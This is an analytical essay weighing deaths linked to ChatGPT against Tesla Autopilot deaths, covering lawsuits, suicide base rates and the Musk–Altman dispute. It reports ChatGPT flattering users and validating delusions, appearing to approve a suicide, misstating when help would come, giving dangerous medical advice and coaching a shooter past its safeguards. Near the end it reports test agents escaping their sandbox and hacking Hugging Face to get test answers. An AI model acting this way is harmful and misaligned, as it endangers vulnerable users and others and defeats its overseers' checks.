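Tesla used the word "misuse" about its drivers, and NHTSA's answer that the misuse was foreseeable could also apply to ChatGPT. It is easy to foresee that an unhappy teenager will confide in a program that converses like a friend. OpenAI has also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over long conversations, which people in distress are likely to have. But it said so after Adam's death, so the admission doesn't prove that the company knew about the weakness while he was alive.

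### The suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 two organisations that sue technology companies filed seven more cases in California. One of them, Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), announced the cases as "ChatGPT suicide lawsuits", but only four are about deaths, those of Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking and Ceccanti. In the other three, the plaintiffs are alive and are suing over delusions and other psychological harm.

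All seven suits blame GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The lawyers say that OpenAI released it too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", Fortune (2025) reported. A sycophantic chatbot tends to flatter its users and agree with them, whether or not they are right. The lawyers also argue that GPT-4o's memory for intimate details, its human mannerisms, its prompts for another reply and its availability at any hour together made people dependent on it.

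A memorandum by the same lawyers, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), summarises each case. It says of every one of the dead, Adam Raine included, that they "died as the result of ChatGPT caused harms such as AI-related delusional disorder". That is a legal theory pasted in five times, and it hides how much the allegations differ:

- Ceccanti went to hospital with a psychotic episode. He later went back to ChatGPT and gave up therapy, and his widow blames the chatbot for the delusions.
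- Shamblin, according to his parents, received messages from ChatGPT in his last hours that seemed to approve of what he was about to do.
- Enneking's family says ChatGPT told him that it would alert the authorities only to imminent and specific plans. He then described such a plan, and nobody came.
- Lacey, the youngest of the four, had turned to ChatGPT for help. The suit says it gave him dangerous information instead.

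If these accounts are accurate, ChatGPT made one man's illness worse, encouraged a second man, and gave a third a false idea of when someone would step in. A jury could believe one family and not the others.

The lawyers point out that all eight cases, counting Raine's, involve GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. That cluster could be a sign of a fault in the model. At Mountain View, the best evidence against Autosteer was that it had made the same wrong turn before. But the lawyers chose these cases themselves, and their memorandum says ChatGPT gained more than 200 million weekly users between March and August 2025. With that growth, the number of people who died after using it would have risen even if the model had been harmless.

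OpenAI supported putting the cases before one judge. The lawyers expected it to raise the same defences in all eight. If they were right, its answer to the Raines is probably similar to what it will argue in the other cases.

### The killing in Connecticut

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, and then himself. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. In the published conversations, ChatGPT told him his fears were justified and found hidden meaning in ordinary objects, including a restaurant receipt.

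Adams's heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. Soelberg's estate has also sued OpenAI. The estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, write that he spent hundreds of hours with ChatGPT in the months before he killed Adams.

OpenAI argued that the federal case brought by Soelberg's estate was too similar to the one in state court, but a judge let both go ahead, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The judge ruled on procedure, not on whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

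Hagens Berman describes a "delusional world that Mr. Soelberg was more than ready to believe". This concedes a good deal, because a man that ready to believe in a plot might have found confirmation of it elsewhere, and people with persecutory delusions killed relatives long before there were chatbots. Still, such a man rarely has a companion that agrees with him at any hour and never gets frightened or calls a doctor. The case that ChatGPT made things worse looks stronger here than in most of the suicides, because the published replies endorse the belief he acted on.

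### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, at 29. About five months later, her parents found that she had talked for months to ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about it in The New York Times.

ChatGPT helped the 29-year-old woman with the note she left. It also told her to seek more help, and nobody says that it urged her to die. TMZ's *Sam Altman Confronted About ChatGPT Helping 29-Year-Old Woman Edit Her Suicide Notes* (2026) recounts that a Vanity Fair interviewer raised the case with Altman in October 2026 and said that ChatGPT "did not tell her to kill herself". An OpenAI publicist tried to move the conversation on.

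Altman answered anyway and called these "some of the hardest questions that we face". He said some people talk to a chatbot when they aren't comfortable with a human therapist, and that there are good and bad versions of this. He also said OpenAI shouldn't give researchers users' private conversations without the users' consent.

The complaint in this case is that ChatGPT didn't call anyone, as a human therapist who heard the same things could have. Talking to Harry may also have made it easier for her to hide how ill she was from people who could have helped. But it may have kept her going for a while too, and we can't tell from the conversations alone which effect was larger.

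### What a chat log can prove

A chat log is in some ways better evidence than a car's telemetry. It preserves every word ChatGPT wrote, with the time, so an investigator doesn't have to reconstruct what the product did. But telemetry also records the physical result, such as the wheel angle and the speed at impact, while a chat log can't record how the words affected the user. Autosteer physically turned Walter Huang's car toward the barrier, whereas a user may already have been certain of a delusion before ChatGPT agreed with it.

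As with Autopilot, the answer depends on what would have taken the product's place. Without ChatGPT, a person in despair might have talked to a friend, a crisis line, a stranger online who was crueller than the chatbot, or nobody. ChatGPT may have replaced better help for some of these people, though others may have had none available.

Mental illness makes it harder to judge ChatGPT's role in a death. Alex Taylor had diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The police shot him after he became convinced that OpenAI had killed a conscious being he knew through ChatGPT. Critics of the lawsuits can fairly say that people like him were already in danger. That is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT was the only cause of his death, but it could still have been a necessary one, just as Huang's death required both the steering error and the damaged crash cushion. The law doesn't usually excuse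 a company because the person it harmed was fragile.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, writes that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The group alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, his father says the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

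This removes OpenAI's most natural defence, but it doesn't settle the matter. Teenagers can hide depression from their parents, and a boy may look for philosophy about suffering because he is already unhappy. The strongest part of the claim is that ChatGPT raised these subjects "unprompted". If the full log shows that it did, and that it kept returning to them, it would be hard to argue that ChatGPT was only responding to subjects he brought up.

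### Bad advice

Some deaths linked to ChatGPT are not suicides. In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued over his accidental overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that they allege he followed ChatGPT's advice about combining substances. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death earlier that year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

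Cause should be easier to establish in these two cases. The parents need to show that ChatGPT gave the advice, that she followed it and that she died for lack of the drug. A chat log, a pharmacy record and a post-mortem could establish most of that, without anyone having to work out how a conversation affected her mood. She already wanted to lower the dose when she asked, because she felt the medication slowed her thinking, so she might have tried it without ChatGPT. But she would have had to plan the reduction herself or ask a doctor, who would presumably have warned her.

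### When the dead never used ChatGPT

On 10 February 2026, three weeks after Musk and Altman's exchange, a shooter killed eight people, most of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier, after flagging it for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the activity didn't amount to a credible or imminent plan, and nobody told the police.

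The families mainly allege that people at OpenAI knew enough to warn someone and decided not to. They also allege that ChatGPT itself was defective. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

Whether a call to the police would have saved anyone depends on how they would have responded. OpenAI could reasonably worry about reporting many people who write violent fiction or vent their anger and never hurt anyone. But its staff had already singled out this account, and some thought it pointed to real violence. After the shooting, OpenAI changed its rules on when to notify the police.

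Seven families sued OpenAI in April over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. Thirty more plaintiffs had joined by September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the claims. The government of British Columbia is also suing the company.

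On 5 December 2026, CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* reported that a California judge had ordered the shooter's conversations made public. OpenAI had fought to keep them secret. Their release will let outsiders check the Mother Jones report, but outsiders can't check the crash narratives that Tesla redacts.

OpenAI faces a similar suit in Florida. A gunman killed two men at Florida State University in April 2025 after ChatGPT answered his practical questions, and the widow of one of them sued the company in May 2026.

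### The lawsuits by December 2026

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, combined twelve suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and paused them until a trial judge took over. They included the Raines' suit, the seven from November and the one by Adams's estate. The Raines and Adams's estate had opposed combining the cases.

In June, a mother sued OpenAI over the suicide of her 24-year-old daughter, who had confided in ChatGPT that night, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Florida's government sued the same month. Thirteen more complaints followed over two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The twelve combined suits, the 37 Tumbler Ridge claims, Florida's suit and these thirteen add up to more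 than 60.

The number of suits is a poor measure of the number of deaths, because one shooting led to more than half of those claims, and many of the others are about people who survived or about children's data.

The states mainly argue that OpenAI told parents and other customers that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They cite suicides and violence as examples, but they are suing over what the company said, so a state can win without proving that ChatGPT killed any particular person. The same applies to California's case against Tesla over the name "Autopilot".

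None of the rulings described above decides whether ChatGPT caused a death. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's words are a product, for which a maker can be liable, or speech, which the US Constitution protects. In May 2025, in a case against another company, Character.AI, a federal judge said she was "not prepared" to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. On 1 December 2026, KQED reported that families in a San Francisco courtroom were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

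A count on Dupré's terms today would be much higher than nine. Adding Rottenberg, the man whose mother sued in January, the 24-year-old woman, Habib, Nelson and the woman with epilepsy to the eight people she identified makes 14. The two shootings bring the total to 24. Other people killed 11 of the 24, and it would be odd to describe their deaths in the same words as Adam Raine's.

### OpenAI's estimate of users in distress

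In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dupré converts these percentages to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, based on 800 million users. The article describes those as monthly users, but the percentages apply to weekly users. With the 700 million weekly users that OpenAI claimed in August 2025, the 1.2 million would be 1.05 million, which is still around a million.

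This is an estimate of how many people show signs of suicidal planning while talking to ChatGPT. It doesn't measure how many of them die, or whether talking to the chatbot made them better or worse. Adding up the weekly figures wouldn't give a yearly total, because many of the same people probably appear repeatedly. The estimate also depends on how well OpenAI detects such conversations, and it leaves out people who hide their intentions.

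Very large numbers of people in danger use ChatGPT. Some of them will die after using it even if it does no harm, so a list of such deaths can't by itself show that the product is dangerous. But if ChatGPT's replies raise or lower the risk even slightly, they could cause or prevent many deaths in a group this size, and the prevented deaths would never appear in a lawsuit.

In a 2025 study, researchers at Stanford University found that chatbots sometimes respond to people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis in ways that could make a crisis worse. That is evidence about what chatbots write. To learn whether they raise the risk of suicide, researchers would need to follow users and similar people who don't use chatbots and compare what happens to them, which is difficult because people may turn to ChatGPT when they are already getting worse. The families' lawyers go well beyond such evidence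 when they write that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". "Chatbot psychosis" isn't a recognised diagnosis, and much of what the public knows about it comes from journalists' accounts of individual cases.

### Who keeps count

The counts by Dupré and DogeDesigner don't come from an official register. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that includes some of these cases, but the monitor is based on news articles and uses AI to write its summaries. The OECD warns readers not to treat the summaries as its official views. The monitor's entry *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) covers all seven November suits, so counting entries doesn't give the number of deaths.

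The monitor also treats accusations as facts too quickly. The OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes*, about a deposition Musk gave, says the existence of lawsuits and investigations "confirms that these harms have materialized", but a lawsuit confirms only that someone has made a claim.

Many of the recent Autopilot deaths are on record because Tesla had to report them to NHTSA. The ChatGPT deaths mostly became public because a family sued, a parent wrote an essay or a reporter investigated a killing. All of these depend on someone finding the conversations. Sophie Rottenberg's parents took five months to find hers, and other families may never think to look.

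## Whether the two death counts can be compared

Altman seems to have been implying that Autopilot is linked to more deaths than ChatGPT, so Musk is in no position to warn people off ChatGPT. The published counts at the time were probably 54 verified deaths for Autopilot and nine for ChatGPT.

The two death counts give some support to the claim that Musk is inconsistent, but almost none to the claims that ChatGPT is the safer product or that his warning is wrong.

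### Whether Musk was inconsistent

Musk treated a handful of deaths linked to ChatGPT as reason enough to keep people away from it. By that standard, people should stay away from Autopilot too, yet he recommends it. The size of Altman's number hardly matters to this charge of inconsistency, which would be just as strong if Autopilot were linked to nine deaths.

Musk could defend recommending Tesla's systems despite the deaths by arguing that they prevent more deaths than they are involved in. To be consistent, he would then have to judge ChatGPT by its net effect too, including how many people it has helped, but his warning considered only the deaths linked to it.

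OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, made a similar charge at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that spring. He implied that Musk's worries about safety "seemed to sharpen whenever someone else had the wheel", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Musk had argued that nobody trying to make money from AI could be trusted to build it safely, and later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that he also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial.

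Altman is open to the same charge. In the text Complex published, he wrote that the ChatGPT deaths "deserve to be treated with respect". A few sentences later he used more than 50 other deaths as a retort, without suggesting that any of those might be complicated too. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) makes a similar point based on the May testimony, that no head of an AI company can easily pose as morally superior.

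A hypocrite can still give good advice, as a doctor who smokes does when telling patients not to. Hypocrisy matters more when listeners have to take the speaker's word, but Musk was repeating a count that anyone could have checked against lawsuits and news stories.

In September 2026, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, Altman said that no company should make its safety depend on what rivals do, according to Constantin (2026), in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*. This undercuts his earlier reply, because if that principle is right, Tesla's record has no bearing on what OpenAI owes ChatGPT's users.

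Musk's warning was right if ChatGPT leaves people worse off than they would be without it, and deaths in Teslas can't help settle whether it does. The answer may well differ between a suicidal teenager and an adult planning a holiday, though Musk's phrase "your loved ones" covers both.

### Fifty-four deaths against nine

The claim that ChatGPT is safer needs more than the charge of hypocrisy does, because the two counts would have to measure roughly the same thing. They differ in at least six ways:

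| | Autopilot | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How deaths become known | Tesla's mandatory reports, investigations, news | Lawsuits, news, relatives' accounts |
| Amount of use | At least 9.4 billion miles, including FSD | About 900 million users a week |
| What the product does | Steers and controls speed | Writes replies to a person |
| Who has died | Tesla drivers, passengers, people outside the car | Users, and people whom users killed |
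| What the maker controls | Software in cars that customers own | Software on servers that OpenAI runs or rents |
| Main benefit claimed | Fewer crashes, easier driving | Help with work, study and everyday problems |

The counts also cover different periods. The 54 Autopilot deaths go back to 2016, while nearly all the deaths behind the figure of nine happened in 2025. In the year to October 2025, Wikipedia's verified Autopilot total rose by ten, to 54. So the two products were publicly linked to about the same number of deaths over roughly the same year, and most of the gap in Altman's comparison comes from Autopilot's longer history.

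The deaths are also found in different ways, since Tesla has to report fatal crashes that happen with Autopilot on and OpenAI has no comparable duty to report a user's suicide. If Autopilot deaths became known only through families and reporters, fewer would be counted, because news stories often don't mention driver assistance.

ChatGPT has far more users than Autopilot, as Altman pointed out. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) put the number at around 900 million a week in February, the month after the exchange. OpenAI later announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that the number had passed a billion.

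Miles and users can't be compared directly, but converting both to hours gives a rough idea of the difference. The 9.4 billion miles that Tesla drivers are known to have driven with Autopilot and FSD in a decade would take about 157 million hours at an average of 60 mph. If each of 900 million people used ChatGPT for ten minutes a week, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would spend about that long on it every week (150 million hours).

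Dividing deaths by hours of use would therefore make ChatGPT look far safer, but the result would mean very little, because everyone in a car at 70 mph is exposed to a fatal crash, while someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe faces almost no risk. A more useful figure would be the death rate for conversations with people who are suicidal, delusional or about to act on dangerous advice, but nobody has published one.

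### How many users would die by suicide anyway

A group of 900 million people will include many who die by suicide, whatever software they use. In 2021 the global rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to UN News (2025). Applied to ChatGPT's users, that gives:

900,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 = 80,100 deaths a year

This is about 1,540 deaths a week. With a billion users, it would be 89,000 a year. These are the numbers of deaths we would expect if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

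The estimate is rough because users aren't a random sample of the world's population. UN News gives regional rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. Applied to 900 million users, those rates would put the total between 36,000 and about 104,000. The 8.9 rate is also age-standardised, or adjusted to a standard mix of ages, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). ChatGPT's users have a different mix, with few small children, who almost never die by suicide.

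The suicide data are also weak. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated suicides in 183 countries for 2021, but only 86 had good death records. The other 97, where it relied on modelling, account for about 61% of suicides. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* warns that officials often misclassify suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent. These weaknesses don't change the conclusion that tens of thousands of users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT were harmless.

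Altman had made a similar estimate in September 2025, four months before his exchange with Musk. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide worldwide, and that if 10% of them used ChatGPT, that would be 1,500 a week. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said, according to Fortune (2025). "Maybe we could have said something better."

Altman's 1,500 a week comes to 78,000 a year, very close to 80,100. Both calculations multiply the world's suicides by the share of the world's people who use ChatGPT, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. His figure of 15,000 suicides a week worldwide was slightly high, since WHO's total of 727,000 for 2021 works out at about 14,000 a week, which would have given him 1,400.

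Some coverage misreported the estimate. Madhyamam's *OpenAI considers alerting authorities over suicidal users* reported that up to 1,500 users a week might be talking to ChatGPT about suicide. That figure is an estimate of how many users die by suicide each week, and many of them may never have mentioned suicide to ChatGPT. The number who do mention it is hundreds of times larger. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users would be 1.35 million people out of 900 million.

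False alarms may also inflate the larger number. OpenAI states in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real cases. Because suicidal planning is rare, even a small error rate can produce a large share of false alarms. If one user in 1,000 is planning suicide, and the software catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, about half of the people it flags are not planning suicide.

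The 80,000 deaths are not evidence that ChatGPT is harmful, because people would die at this rate even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. If OpenAI had to report every suicide by someone who had used ChatGPT that week, much as Tesla reports crashes with Autopilot on, it would file about 1,500 reports a week. Comparing that total with Altman's 50 could make ChatGPT look far more dangerous than Autopilot, without any evidence that ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

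The calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either, because it assumes that the product has no effect on its users' suicide rate. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that rate by 1%, about 800 more or fewer people would die each year. That is far more than any published count of deaths linked to ChatGPT or Autopilot, but the change wouldn't be visible in a list of lawsuits.

If ChatGPT changed the world's suicide rate by about 1%, the effect would be hard to distinguish from the usual movement from one year to the next. The rate fell by about that much between 2019 and 2021, from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000. WHO's latest estimates also stop at 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show any effect it has had.

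Platformer's question of how far chatbots trigger or worsen these conditions is still the most important one. Platformer notes that chatbots' agreeable manner can comfort people and can also push some of them deeper into delusion. Both probably happen, but nobody has measured which is more common.

### What the products do, and to whom

The most obvious difference between the products is that Autopilot moves a car, while ChatGPT produces words that a person may or may not act on. A suicide involves a decision by the person who dies, unlike the death of a passenger whose car steers into a barrier. However, illness may have left the person who died by suicide with very little freedom to decide otherwise.

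The difference is smaller for many of the actual deaths. In Mountain View, Autopilot steered the car toward the barrier, which no chatbot can do. But at Williston and Delray Beach, the main complaint was that Autopilot had led the drivers to stop watching the road. Like most of the claims against ChatGPT, this is a claim about a product's effect on someone's behaviour. It is easier to support for Autopilot because long-standing research shows how badly people monitor automation.

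People also care whether the dead had chosen to use the product. Marquette noted that most of those killed in Autopilot crashes were driving the Tesla. Seven of the eight identifiable people in the count of nine ChatGPT deaths had used the chatbot themselves. The eighth was Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her. The pattern changed three weeks after the exchange, when the shooting in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people who had no say in whether the shooter used ChatGPT.

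A warning like Musk's can help only people who can avoid the product, such as a parent who can, at least in principle, keep a child off ChatGPT. It can't protect a motorcyclist who has to share the road with Autopilot. Users of either product may still benefit from a warning, but some of the people at risk need a regulator or a better design.

OpenAI has more control over its product than Tesla does. It can change ChatGPT for everyone at once, while Tesla has to deliver updates to each car. Tesla failed 13 times to deliver an update to Walter Huang's car. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model gave acceptable replies 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous model.

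Those are large improvements in how often ChatGPT's replies follow OpenAI's guidelines, but nobody knows how many deaths, if any, the update prevented. People can also disagree about what the right reply is, and the mental health clinicians who rated the answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Tesla's engineers don't have that problem, because everyone agrees that a car shouldn't drive into a truck.

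Switching off the two products also has different consequences. When Tesla locks a driver out of Autopilot, he has to steer for himself, as drivers ordinarily do. If OpenAI cuts off someone in despair, that person might call a friend or might be left alone. In September 2025 Altman told Carlson that OpenAI was considering contacting the authorities when a minor talked seriously about suicide and the company couldn't reach the parents. He acknowledged that this would conflict with users' privacy.

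### The best case for comparing them

Despite these differences, there is some basis for comparing the two products, because each depends on the user's judgement. Tesla relies on drivers to keep watching the road, and OpenAI relies on users to tell helpful replies from harmful ones and to seek human help when they need it. Both companies have so many customers that some will inevitably fail to do this, and both have called the result "misuse".

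NHTSA's answer to Tesla about foreseeable misuse seems to apply fairly to OpenAI too. The Raine family's lawyer told PolitiFact it was disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability. OpenAI has written that some harmful content got through because its filter "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", so it can hardly claim to be surprised when a vulnerable user gets a dangerous answer.

One reply is that the two kinds of user fail in different ways. A distracted driver can recover by looking up, but a person in a psychotic episode usually can't tell that his judgement has failed, so telling him to use it is pointless. States also test drivers before they let them on the road, while nobody tests ChatGPT users. These differences are a good reason to treat the two kinds of death separately, but they don't help OpenAI much, because a company that knows some of its users can't protect themselves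 has more reason to build protections into the product.

OpenAI has been moving in that direction and has since described "safety summaries", which carry information about a user's risk from one conversation into the next. They are a little like the strikeouts that Tesla records when a driver ignores warnings, but they change how ChatGPT replies rather than suspending the user.

A regulator could therefore ask both companies what misuse they expected, what they did about it, and what they could have done instead. The regulator could then compare their designs without having to compare 54 deaths with nine.

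### Musk's claim about Grok

Musk had made his own comparison before Altman did. In a deposition for his lawsuit, he said that "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok", but "apparently they have because of ChatGPT", according to Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI’s safety record in deposition, defends xAI’s Grok* (2026). He testified in September 2025, and the court released the transcript in February 2026, according to Particle.news' *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides*.

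The remark helped Musk's case that OpenAI had given up safety for profit, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI In Court To Check ChatGPT's Safety* explains. It is also a much stronger claim than anything in the January posts, since it is about cause ("because of") and covers every Grok user ("nobody"). Musk was under oath, which is a reason to think he believed it, but he could know at most that he hadn't heard of such a case.

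That silence is stronger evidence the more likely he was to hear of a death linked to Grok. If Grok had a twentieth of ChatGPT's users and was equally dangerous, nine deaths publicly linked to ChatGPT would imply about 0.45 for Grok. The chance of Grok having none would then be about 64%. The twentieth is only an example, but Grok would need to be much closer to ChatGPT in size before the absence of cases became good evidence that it was safer.

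The base rate of suicide is another reason for doubt. A twentieth of 900 million is 45 million people, and at the global rate about 4,000 of them would die by suicide in a year. If Grok had anything like that many users, some of them have almost certainly died by suicide. Nobody seems to have checked whether Grok played any part, so its role is unknown.

Researchers and journalists have paid more attention to ChatGPT than to Grok. A RAND study published in August 2025 tested how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about suicide. The chatbots generally refused the most dangerous requests but were inconsistent on less extreme ones, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025). The study did not test Grok.

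A lack of news reports linking a product to deaths is weak evidence that it played no part in any. Until Electrek matched the federal reports to the crashes in Vineland, Moraine and Buena Vista Township, a newspaper reader would have thought that driver assistance had nothing to do with the deaths there. Electrek could find the link because Tesla had to report those crashes. xAI has no similar duty to report the suicides of Grok's users.

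### Altman on harm and accident reports

Any comparison of harm also has to consider what people would lose by giving up the products. In October 2026 Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and for people "having the agency". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* that he made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI.

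Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, took this as proof that Altman would "throw humanity under the bus". That is unfair, because the idea is fairly ordinary. People accept deaths from cars, medicines and swimming pools because they value what these things provide. Altman listed hacks, scams and misuse as harms, and the published quotations don't mention suicide.

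Altman said he wouldn't give up AI's benefits for a guarantee of "zero scams" and no misuse, but nobody can offer him that guarantee. OpenAI has to decide whether a particular safeguard prevents enough harm to justify its drawbacks. For example, it could end long conversations about suicide sooner, or keep the erotica and remove the flattery. Altman's belief that people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI doesn't help with these decisions, because most of that good would remain with or without the safeguard.

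Musk defends Tesla with the same argument, and it works better for cars. Driver assistance is supposed to prevent crashes, so in principle someone could subtract the deaths it causes from the deaths it prevents. ChatGPT mostly saves people time or gives them knowledge or company, and no calculation can convert those benefits into lives. Some conversations may also have kept people alive, but those are even harder to count than the deaths.

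Altman made a more useful suggestion three weeks earlier, at the Salesforce conference. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that he said "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" and cited the Federal Aviation Administration and the NTSB as models to copy.

Altman was talking about a different kind of accident, described in Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026). During a test, OpenAI's software agents escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they found the answers to the test. But his proposal would suit deaths linked to chatbots at least as well. The public knows far more about how Autopilot fails than about how ChatGPT does, largely because federal investigators have examined crashes in detail and published their findings.

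Altman seems to want the reporting without much of the compulsion. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) reported that he was "very confident" the industry could develop AI safely. In *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, a Chinese account of the talk, 赵 adds that he believes companies can do this without outside force. 赵 also reports that he credited the safety of flying partly to oversight by federal agencies. The law requires American airlines to tell the NTSB about a crash. Tesla's late and heavily redacted reports suggest that a company might disclose little if it could choose.

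An investigator would also need the conversations, which OpenAI fought to keep secret in the Tumbler Ridge case. Altman's rule that researchers need the user's consent is reasonable for living users, but a user who has died can't consent. In aviation, which has dealt with a similar problem, the NTSB listens to the cockpit recording after a crash and can publish a transcript of the relevant parts, but the law forbids it to release the audio.
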